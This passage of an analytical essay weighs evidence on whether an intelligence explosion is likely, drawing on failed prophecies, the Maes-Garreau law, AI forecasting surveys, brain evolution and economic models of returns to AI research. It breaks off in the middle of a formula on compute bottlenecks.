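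Other people will choose other ratios, and the calculation cannot determine which are right. But anyone who assigns the idea's popularity a ratio of 5 must explain why the idea would have been only one-fifth as likely to catch on if it were false.

### Predictions of the end

People have predicted the end of the present age for thousands of years, and they have nearly always been wrong. This record is a better argument against the Singularity than its likeness to religion. St Paul wrote to the Thessalonians as if some of them would live to see Christ return. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, worked out from the Book of Daniel that the return would come in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, some of them decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. The radio preacher Harold Camping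 announced the Rapture for 21 May 2011 and the end of the world for 21 October that year.

Using this record is not a genetic fallacy, because it concerns how often predictions of a certain kind have come true. One simple way to turn it into a number is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* attempts without a success, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 in *n* + 2. Suppose that historians have found 200 such predictions, another invented figure, and that all of them failed. The chance for the next one is then

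$$\frac{1}{200 + 2} \approx 0.5\%$$

Someone who treats the Singularity as the next prediction on this list should start at half a per cent, not 10. The measurement with a ratio of 5 would then raise her estimate to only about 2 per cent. A prior this low doesn't rule the Singularity out, but it means she needs much stronger evidence. If the failures are the reason her prior is low, she can't count them again as evidence against the claim.

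Failed predictions of human extinction are less informative than they look, because nobody would be alive to write down a correct one. The list would contain only failures however dangerous the world is. This doesn't apply to Miller's and Camping's predictions, because many people would have witnessed the return of Christ.

The larger difficulty is that the answer depends on the reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. The Singularity belongs to many such sets. Armstrong and Sotala describe how Kurzweil argues from a much more favourable one. Kurzweil notes that many measures of computing have grown exponentially, places AI in the same category, and concludes that AI will grow exponentially too. Suppose that a comparison with technology gives the Singularity a 20 per cent chance, again an invented number. Giving equal weight to technology and prophecy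 produces an estimate of about 10 per cent, while giving nine-tenths of the weight to prophecy lowers it to about 2.5 per cent. We can't work out the right weights from the two records, and technological comparisons have difficulties of their own.

It is reasonable to ask why the earlier predictions failed and whether the same cause is at work again. Miller's prediction failed because the numbers in the Book of Daniel have no connection with what happens in any particular year. The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on machines improving machines, so if it is wrong, it is wrong for a different reason. The predictors may all tend to think that their own generation will see the great event, but that is a much stronger reason to doubt a near date than to doubt a claim without a date. The record of failed predictions also applies most directly to promises of salvation and doom.

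### The Maes-Garreau law

If hope distorts predictions about AI, it should affect the dates people give. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her colleagues expected to escape death by uploading their minds into computers. She gave a talk about this in Linz, Austria, in 1993, titled "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, later described the talk in a book. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and plotted the dates they gave against the year each would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the years matched in every case.

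The journalist Joel Garreau found a similar hope among the people he wrote about in a book on radical technology. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, then named a law after Maes and Garreau. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) defines the point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's law is that most favourable predictions about future technology set dates no later than that point. People usually use the law's name for a stronger claim, that the predicted dates fall just before the predictor's death.

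The evidence for either version was thin. Maes did not publish her talk or keep her data, so nobody can check her evidence. Kelly and a researcher gathered predictions of the Singularity and found that half placed it within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lived to 100. On that assumption, a 40-year-old forecaster has 60 years left, and many honest forecasts would fall within that time. The count also doesn't show that the predicted dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that Kelly's search supports only a very weak version of the law, in which many people predict AI within their own lifetime.

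Kelly also offered an explanation unrelated to the fear of death. He suggested that people find it very hard to picture the world after they are gone because life changes so fast. When they forecast the future, they describe something they can imagine, so they place it within their own lifetimes.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a much larger collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature. It contained 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

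Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, the year with a 50 per cent chance if there was one, and the median expert's answer if the entry was a survey. Some entries required judgement. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could record "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" as predictions fifty years apart, although the forecasters probably meant nearly the same thing.

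For the 55 predictions where the forecaster's year of death could be estimated, Armstrong and Sotala calculated the gap between that year and the predicted arrival of AI. If the strong version of the law were true, most of the gaps would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, were within five years of zero. As a rough comparison, if the gaps were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about 17 per cent would fall in that window by chance, so the predictions are at most slightly concentrated there.

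AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, later cleaned the data and tested the law in another way. If everyone expected to die at 80 and predicted that AI would arrive that year, a 30-year-old forecaster would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be −1, the strongest negative correlation possible. In the cleaned data it was −0.017, which is close to zero.

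Surveys of AI researchers are consistent with this, although they recorded experience, not age. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They found that the number of years since researchers had started a PhD did not predict when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and also found no significant effect of time in the field.

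These results count against only one form of wishful thinking. Maes was talking about uploading, which would save a person's life if it worked, whereas human-level AI would not do so directly. AI Impacts therefore thinks it plausible that the Maes-Garreau law holds for uploading or the Singularity, even though it probably fails for human-level AI. Hope could also lead forecasters of all ages to predict earlier dates by the same amount, which would not show up in a comparison of old and young forecasters. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

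Some evidence suggests that hope is not what draws researchers to the question. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought more about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave more weight to extremely bad outcomes. But Grace and colleagues say this is hard to interpret, since people who were already worried may think about the subject more.

### Always twenty years away

The dates in the collection did show a different pattern, with more than a third falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. One explanation they discuss is that such a date is convenient, because it is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem important but far enough away that nobody can prove the forecaster wrong during their career. The 15 predictions whose dates had already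 passed were distributed similarly, although 15 is too few to establish much.

If people expect AI to arrive on a fixed date, the wait they predict should get shorter every year. If AI is due in 2040, it is forty years away in 2000 and thirty in 2010. In the cleaned data, however, the correlation between the year of a prediction and the length of the wait was slightly positive, at 0.13. This suggests that the expected date moved later as time passed, but the evidence is weak because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

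If forecasters would say "twenty years" in any decade, their forecasts are no evidence of when AI will arrive, just as a stuck thermometer's reading is no evidence of the temperature. But this doesn't show that AI is more than twenty years away. If AI arrives twenty years after one of these forecasts, that forecast will have been correct.

People can share a habit without reading each other's work, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears. This may be true of the early predictions, even though they might look like independent guesses. A participant in an online discussion of the paper *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* had the impression that forecasters very rarely cited one another and that many of the dates were purely personal guesses.

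The forecasts in the large surveys were better than the public statements in one respect, because the expected wait grew shorter as time passed, as it should. In 2016 researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061, and in 2022 they gave the same chance by 2060. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date moved up to 2047. That change may have been too large or too small, but the researchers were at least responding to events.

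### Experts and enthusiasts

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how the person had arrived at the prediction, where 62 predictions had the label "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and Brooks each appeared both with and without that label, so the comparison was partly between people and themselves. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

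Armstrong then compared the groups properly, and Grace published his figures along with the correction. The table shows his figures beside the median dates AI Impacts calculated from its cleaned version of the data, using only predictions made since 2000. AGI (artificial general intelligence) researchers work specifically on building a machine with general abilities.

| Group | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years | Median date (since 2000) | Forecasters (since 2000) |
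|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 | 16 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 | 6 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 | 6 |

The groups clearly differ, though the last two are tiny. Armstrong still saw a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others". AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap between the two kinds of researcher of about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and sixty or more among the least optimistic. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that AGI researchers also typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents in a previous survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

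Experts' optimism about AI may precede their expertise rather than result from it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that people who already expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field, and that the most hopeful of them are more likely to choose AGI. AI Impacts estimates that this effect could account for at most the whole gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, which is roughly two decades.

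AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* adds that people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects, but also that AGI researchers might simply be right, because they are close enough to see what others will learn later. Comparing the groups can't separate these explanations, since all of them would lead AGI researchers to predict earlier dates. It would help to know what the same people predicted before they joined the field, or to wait and see whose dates turn out to be accurate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, reports that insiders have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. Executives also have commercial reasons to predict early success, but their forecasts could still be correct.

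Appeal also affects which forecasts the public hears. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the dates forecast in surveys were roughly a decade later, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference. People with exciting views are more likely to announce them, while surveys also reach people who would never write about the subject. Readers who rely on interviews and books will therefore tend to think that experts expect AI sooner than they do.

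Even in a good survey, influences that have nothing to do with AI affect the forecasts. In 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74 years. Citations and seniority made no measurable difference. In 2023, the Asian group's forecast was still 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

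The wording of the question mattered even more. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about machines that could do every task, the forecast gave an even chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. Enthusiasts and sceptics can therefore accurately quote very different dates from the same survey.

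## What does evidence about natural intelligence show?

Surveys record what researchers expect, but those expectations need supporting evidence. Some of it comes from biology, because evolution turned brains that couldn't do mathematics into brains that can. This evidence is indirect, because no animal has ever redesigned its own brain. Every argument from biology to an intelligence explosion therefore has to extrapolate from creatures that evolution improved to machines that improve themselves.

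### The growth of the human brain

The human and chimpanzee lines split six or seven million years ago. *Australopithecus*, an upright-walking African ape that lived before our own genus, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. *Homo erectus* averaged roughly 900, and people today average about 1,350. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, and the usual estimate for a chimpanzee is 28 billion. The human brain is therefore a little over three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has a little over three times as many neurons, and the two have a very similar general layout.

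In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) puts the difference in size at a factor of about four and uses the history of human evolution to argue that an intelligence explosion is likely. He asks how much ability a mind gains from being made bigger, faster or better organised. He argues that evolution would have left a different record if, as many sceptics think, each equal gain in ability required exponentially more investment than the last.

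Our ancestors didn't need a hundredfold increase in brain size to reach human intelligence. He thinks most of the improvement came from better organisation, because size evolves easily, and if a larger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, it would have appeared much sooner.

Another argument starts from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose that a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and leave more energy for, say, the immune system. But brains grew, which suggests that better organisation made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting when lamps become more efficient, because each unit of light is cheaper.

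He also argues from timing that progress doesn't seem to have slowed. By his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took 1.8 million. This argument is weaker, because nobody can measure how much intelligence each step added. Selection may also have acted increasingly on brains, so that more selection pressure went into each gain.

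Yudkowsky answers with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its bearer's reproductive success by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. The expected time for it to do so, in a population of *N*, is

$$\frac{2 \ln N}{s} \text{ generations}$$

A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000, or 22,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. If the advantage falls to 0.3 per cent, the time rises to 8,750 generations and the chance of spreading at all drops from 6 per cent to 0.6 per cent. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

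But the calculation measures surviving children, not intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that a tiny mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive reward if everyone wanted the cleverest available mate. A machine that designs chips gets no such outsized benefit from being slightly better than other machines.

### From evolution to engineering

Yudkowsky applies this history to machines by combining it with Good's feedback loop. Natural selection did not become a better designer over the course of human evolution, yet it made steady gains. He argues that the gains would accelerate with a designer that improves at each step. This conclusion follows if returns above the human level resemble returns below it, and if engineering gets harder at about the same points as evolution did.

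Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because the intermediate forms are useless, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel. Like Chalmers, Yudkowsky expects such foresight to make intelligence easier to engineer than to evolve. He thinks this holds at every stage, though the advantage could be large at some stages and slight at others. He imagines engineers taking eighty years to build a machine as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach the modern human level. He considers this possible but says it would astonish him, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture. The argument assumes that AI passes through something like the same stages as evolution, but chatbots can draft a contract without ever having used a stone tool, which suggests that it need not.

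The assumption about returns above the human level is less secure, because the record contains no animal more intelligent than us. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains in very recent evolution. Many people with larger-than-average heads are born safely, so the width of the birth canal doesn't explain why brains stopped growing where they did, though it does explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size. Perhaps more brain tissue no longer helped enough to justify the extra food it required, at least for hunter-gatherers.

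Evidence from our own evolution is also subject to a selection effect, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it. Yudkowsky draws on an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to work out how this could mislead us. In an analogy, many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, each of which usually takes much longer than that. The few who succeed will report that the locks took roughly equal times, even if one is ten times harder than another. Similarly, on the rare planets that produce observers, the hardest steps should be spread across the planet's whole history, so one is unlikely to fall in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and us. A hard step could still lie much earlier, for example in the origin of complex cells, so the existence of human beings doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily.

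### Brains and culture

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, attributes human success mainly to culture. Once our ancestors could copy one another reliably, useful discoveries accumulated over generations. On this view, the Moon landing is poor evidence of the power of one human brain, and therefore of what a larger artificial brain could do.

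The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected much of the evidence for the cultural explanation. Patel interviewed him about it in March 2025 in *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. European explorers repeatedly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years, although nothing was wrong with their brains. Bitter cassava contains cyanide, and South American peoples developed a long process for removing it. When traders took the plant to Africa without that process, people ate it badly prepared and were slowly poisoned. The Hadza in Tanzania make good traditional bows without understanding why the compression of the wood matters. Hunters in foraging societies run fastest in their early twenties but bring home the most food in their late thirties, because hunting requires so much knowledge of animals and tracks.

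Henrich also points out that Neanderthals, despite their larger brains, lived in smaller groups and lost out to a larger, better-connected population. He adds that human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 years, perhaps because people specialised and no longer each needed to know everything. But in 2022 the anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski re-examined one version of the claim that brains shrank, and found no such decline.

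Chimpanzees provide a more direct comparison. *Henrich's The Secret of Our Success* (Collins, 2016), a review of Henrich's book, describes tests in which trained chimpanzees often beat people at recalling the order of digits flashed briefly on a screen. Chimpanzees can also settle on the best strategy in a simple guessing game faster than people do. Collins doubts whether this makes their raw brainpower equal to ours. The memory test is weak evidence of equality, because the psychologists Alan Silberberg and David Kearns later found that people could match the best chimpanzee after enough practice.

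The case of the explorers shows that people need the right knowledge as well as a human brain. The foragers who survived had human brains too, so the case doesn't show that knowledge would be enough without one. Yudkowsky similarly says that even if someone could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, the chimpanzees would probably still never understand linear algebra. In Henrich's own account, a bigger brain becomes more useful once other people know things worth learning, and it then makes it possible to learn more. Brains and culture grew together, so the fossil record can't show how much each contributed.

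### Could it happen again?

Even if larger brains made culture possible, they might have produced a gain that can happen only once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that conceptual understanding is a step from zero to one. Humans have already worked out the basics of biology, for example, and nobody can discover them again. Vinding quotes Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says that a mind's ability to understand the general nature of another mind depends mainly on being able to think abstractly, which people can do and goldfish cannot.

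Yudkowsky accepts that human evolution crossed some thresholds of this kind, but he doubts that such a young species has crossed all of them. People still pass on their skills slowly through speech and schooling, and may be only "1%" of the way past the threshold of communication. Printing made a great difference thousands of years after the invention of writing, which is hard to explain if that first 1 per cent had already brought most of the benefit. Nobody knows how many thresholds remain, so Yudkowsky's expectation that some lie ahead is a guess, though a reasonable one.

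The cultural explanation may make advanced AI more important. If people owe their success to sharing knowledge, then machines that can copy all their knowledge have an obvious advantage. Patel suggested this to Henrich, who agreed that AI had great potential to expand what he calls the collective brain, the network of people who learn from each other. But Henrich worried about uniformity, because many inventions begin with a chance meeting or a mistake in copying. A million identical machines might produce fewer new ideas than a smaller, more varied group.

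How well minds combine also depends on their institutions. *What Makes Us Smart* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes legal, political and scientific institutions that can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". Yudkowsky takes a 1999 chess game as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently. The chess champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from young chess stars, and he won after 62 moves. However, Yudkowsky notes that Kasparov was reading his opponents' discussions, which makes the result much less informative.

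Comparing a machine with one person may therefore set the wrong standard. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that such comparisons leave out something essential about human intelligence. A machine could be a better scientist than anyone alive and still contribute less than the whole scientific community. This matters most for the version of the intelligence explosion in which a single machine overtakes the world.

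### Is there a ladder of minds?

Hanson also doubts that intelligence is a single thing that a designer could improve all at once. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks it consists of many tools, most useful only for certain tasks. If so, making a mind much more intelligent would mean improving many separate parts.

Kevin Kelly, who named the Maes-Garreau law, made a more radical objection in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that minds differ along many dimensions, not along a single scale with insects at the bottom and geniuses near the top. A squirrel remembers where it has buried thousands of acorns, which few people could do, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than anyone. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He added that no machine can be the best at everything, because engineers have to make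 trade-offs.

In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter say that human intelligence is inseparable from having a body with needs, and that an AI model has no body and no needs. They think it makes no sense to ask whether people or AI models are more intelligent, because a model drafts contracts better than nearly all of us but fails at some tasks that any child can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a linear scale of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), and use the term "strange intelligence" for a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that doesn't follow the patterns we know from people.

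The best evidence that intelligence is a single quantity comes from mental testing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers confirmed the pattern across many kinds of test, and a single statistical factor, called *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. This doesn't prove that the brain has one general power, because Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern appears when tests draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent abilities.

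*g* does not provide a scale for machines either, because it describes how people differ from one another. Even among people, its connection with brain size is weak. Henrich gives a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ, so size accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. He also doubts that IQ tests measure an ability that is equally useful everywhere. The herders he studies in northern Namibia, for example, need above all to find their way across open country.

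Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that doesn't depend on human tests. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and write the score of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so a maze whose program is one bit longer counts half as much. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. An agent that can play only chess gets a low score, no matter how well it plays.

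The formula shows that "more intelligent" can have an exact meaning without a human model. But no computer can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the ranking also depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the programs. Changing the language changes which environments count most, and can move an agent from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. Kelly could reasonably object that choosing a language is another way of choosing the weights.

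His objection weakens claims such as "each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker", which need a scale of intelligence. It has less force against superintelligence itself, because we can compare a machine with the best humans separately in physics, law, engineering and every other field. If the machine is far ahead in practically all of them, we don't need to combine the scores. Trade-offs within one design don't rule out such a machine either, because a large computer can run many specialised programs side by side.

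### Proposed limits

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on the body and surroundings as well as the brain. He doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus on the sea floor would survive for more than a few days. Most of our abilities, he wrote, depend on the tools, books and institutions around us. He therefore argued that improving the brain alone would soon bring little benefit, because the body or surroundings would limit what it could do.

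Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats any other when their results are averaged over every logically possible problem. That December, Yudkowsky replied that we don't face every logically possible problem. The real world has regularities, and a method that exploits them can do better on nearly all the problems people care about. Humans have used general methods to live in the Arctic and land on the Moon, though they evolved in neither place. The theorem therefore doesn't limit intelligence to the human level. Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger as an argument about speed, because a more intelligent mind may still have to wait for tools, materials and experimental results.

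In *Wetware* (2009), the Cambridge cell biologist Dennis Bray describes a living cell as a chemical computer in which many kinds of protein act as switches. His *Brain Versus Machine* (2012) applies this idea to the Singularity debate. If each neuron does far more than switch on and off, copying a brain will take far more computing power than comparing the number of neurons with the number of transistors suggests. This is a serious problem for brain emulation, although much of a cell's chemistry serves to keep the cell alive and may not need to be copied. It is less of a problem for machines that produce similar results by other means.

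Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, but in *The Slowdown Hypothesis* (2012) they doubt that it would lead to a Singularity. They argue from the recent history of neuroscience and AI that progress tends to slow, not accelerate, as researchers get closer to the human mind. In autumn 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and rapid progress followed. This progress counts against the trend they described, although it doesn't show what will happen once machines do most of the research.

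The book that contained their chapter also printed a reply by Yudkowsky, whose fullest case against such a slowdown is in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argues that human researchers have invented writing, science and computers but have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, so past research shows what fairly constant minds can do. He also sees no reason for the difficulty of building intelligence to rise sharply just above the human level, which he thinks has no special place in nature. But the difficulty could rise gradually throughout, and evidence that research gets harder would then still matter.

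### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Signals travel at about 100 metres per second in the fastest nerve fibres and about 200,000 kilometres per second in optical cable. A nerve signal needs roughly 1.5 milliseconds to cross the 15 centimetres of a human brain. In that time a signal in a cable can travel 300 kilometres, so a machine could be about that wide before delays between its parts became as long as those in a brain. The birth canal also limits how large a human head can be at birth, a constraint machines don't have.

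Neurons also fire slowly, around 100 times per second, so anything a person does within a second can involve at most about 100 sequential steps. Yudkowsky calculates that if humans had talked nonstop for 150,000 years, at one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. An ordinary processor carries out a hundred times as many steps in a day. Each step is only a simple operation, however, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than raw speed.

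A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can draw 700. Our ancestors had to find food to power their brains, whereas a company can buy electricity, so energy limited the evolution of brains more tightly than it limits the design of one machine. But AI hardware is still far less efficient than the brain, and large numbers of artificial researchers would need power stations and chip factories that take years to build.

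Perhaps the biggest difference is that engineers can copy a trained AI model with all its skills as soon as they have a computer to run it on, while a new scientist needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education. But people keep learning as they work. Riemer and Peter point out that the internal settings of today's language models stay fixed while people use them, and that making a model more capable takes another expensive round of training.

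Faster thinking would not speed up every kind of research equally. Yudkowsky says that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait their turn to use the same telescopes. But he notes that most laboratories close at night, which suggests that a lack of instruments isn't limiting their work. An AI that needed better instruments would work on building them, though he concedes that this takes longer than rewriting software.

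One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows how long the physical steps can take. In 2013 he suggested that if thought alone could solve protein structure prediction (working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence), molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. Biologists now use it every day, but nobody has built the molecular factories he described. Solving the scientific problem was not enough to produce the technology, though this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he had a superintelligence in mind and AlphaFold is a specialised program that doesn't design machines.

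### Possibility and speed

Believing that more-than-human intelligence is possible requires only modest assumptions. Brains exist, so matter can be intelligent. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not visibly larger than average, yet his scientific output was far more than twice an average person's. Human brains also evolved under limits on food, head size and nerve speed that don't apply to machines, so it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had produced the most capable mind that physics allows.

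To forecast speed, someone would have to know how much ability a given effort adds above the human level. Biology doesn't provide that number, and Yudkowsky himself writes that the growth of the brain "tells us very little quantitatively" about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that steady progress up to the human level had a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the fossil record if returns stay high above that level, and a 60 per cent chance if they fall. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a person's belief in high returns from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. The ratio is small because the fossil record covers only minds up to our own, and a slowdown just above the human level would have left the same fossils.

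## What does evidence about artificial intelligence show?

The records of AI research are more useful than fossils for judging speed, because they show how much work went into the software and how much it improved. They let people ask a question about runaway self-improvement that has a measurable answer. If AI does its own research and has just become twice as efficient, will the next doubling take less time than the last one, or more?

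### The growth equation

Economists usually describe research with two opposing effects: more researchers make progress faster, but the easy discoveries run out. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Let R stand for research input, the amount of work that goes into improving the software. The growth rate of A is then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

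where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double the growth rate, because they repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same team can achieve.

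While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire them. If AI does all of it, R depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth therefore accelerates if r, which is λ divided by β, is greater than 1. When growth is steady, r is the number of doublings of software efficiency produced by each doubling of cumulative research effort. Economists call r the returns to research.

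Suppose AI does all the research. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, r is 1.5 and the result is an intelligence explosion, with each doubling taking about 16 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take about 5.0, 4.2 and 3.6 months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 31 months. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1, r is 0.5 and there is no intelligence explosion, even though AI still does all the research, because each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling again takes six months, the next three take about 8.5, 12 and 17 months, and ten doublings take 37 years.

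Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite within a finite time if r stays above 1. But software efficiency must have a limit, so r has to fall eventually. The practical question is how many times efficiency will double before that happens. And as with Vinge's very fast dog, software that becomes a thousand times more efficient need not become a thousand times more intelligent.

### How large is r?

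Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb collected the best-known data on how research gets harder in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Thorstad uses this result to argue against an intelligence explosion.

Chip research increased 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or 21 times in all. Each doubling of research therefore brought about five doublings of chip density, so r was about 5. For the US economy as a whole, the four economists' figures imply an r of only about a third. Research became harder in both cases, so the increase in chip research isn't strong evidence that r is below 1.

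In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated r for several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good data because its developers log every change they test. For computer vision it was about 1.4, with a much wider margin of error.

Language models are the most relevant case and among the hardest to measure. In another 2024 study, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.5 times a year, with a range of 0.9 to 2.4. If research input doubled once a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, r would have the same estimate and range. If research input instead doubled every eight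 months, the central estimate of r would fall to 1. The data therefore do not settle whether r is above or below the critical value of 1.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, but they were far from certain. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for r and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r were 1.2, progress would accelerate gently. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling would take about 7 per cent less time than the last.

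One reason to suspect that such estimates are too high is that researchers had more chips for their experiments every year, which helped them improve the software. Anyone who credits all of the progress to the researchers will overestimate what more researchers could do with the same chips.

### Would experiments run short of chips?

The strongest reason to expect an explosion is the number of researchers that AI could supply. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's view that only "double digits" of top researchers might be behind today's biggest innovations, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI system that matched them. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast.

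But AI researchers test most of their ideas by training a model and seeing how it performs. If a company gains a million researchers but no more chips, they must share the chips it has, and most will spend their time waiting. How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, or σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, neither thinking nor experiments can make up for a shortage of the other.

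Suppose that labour L and computing power K both start at 1 and matter equally. If σ is 0.5, research input is

$$R = \frac{2}{1/L + 1/K}$$

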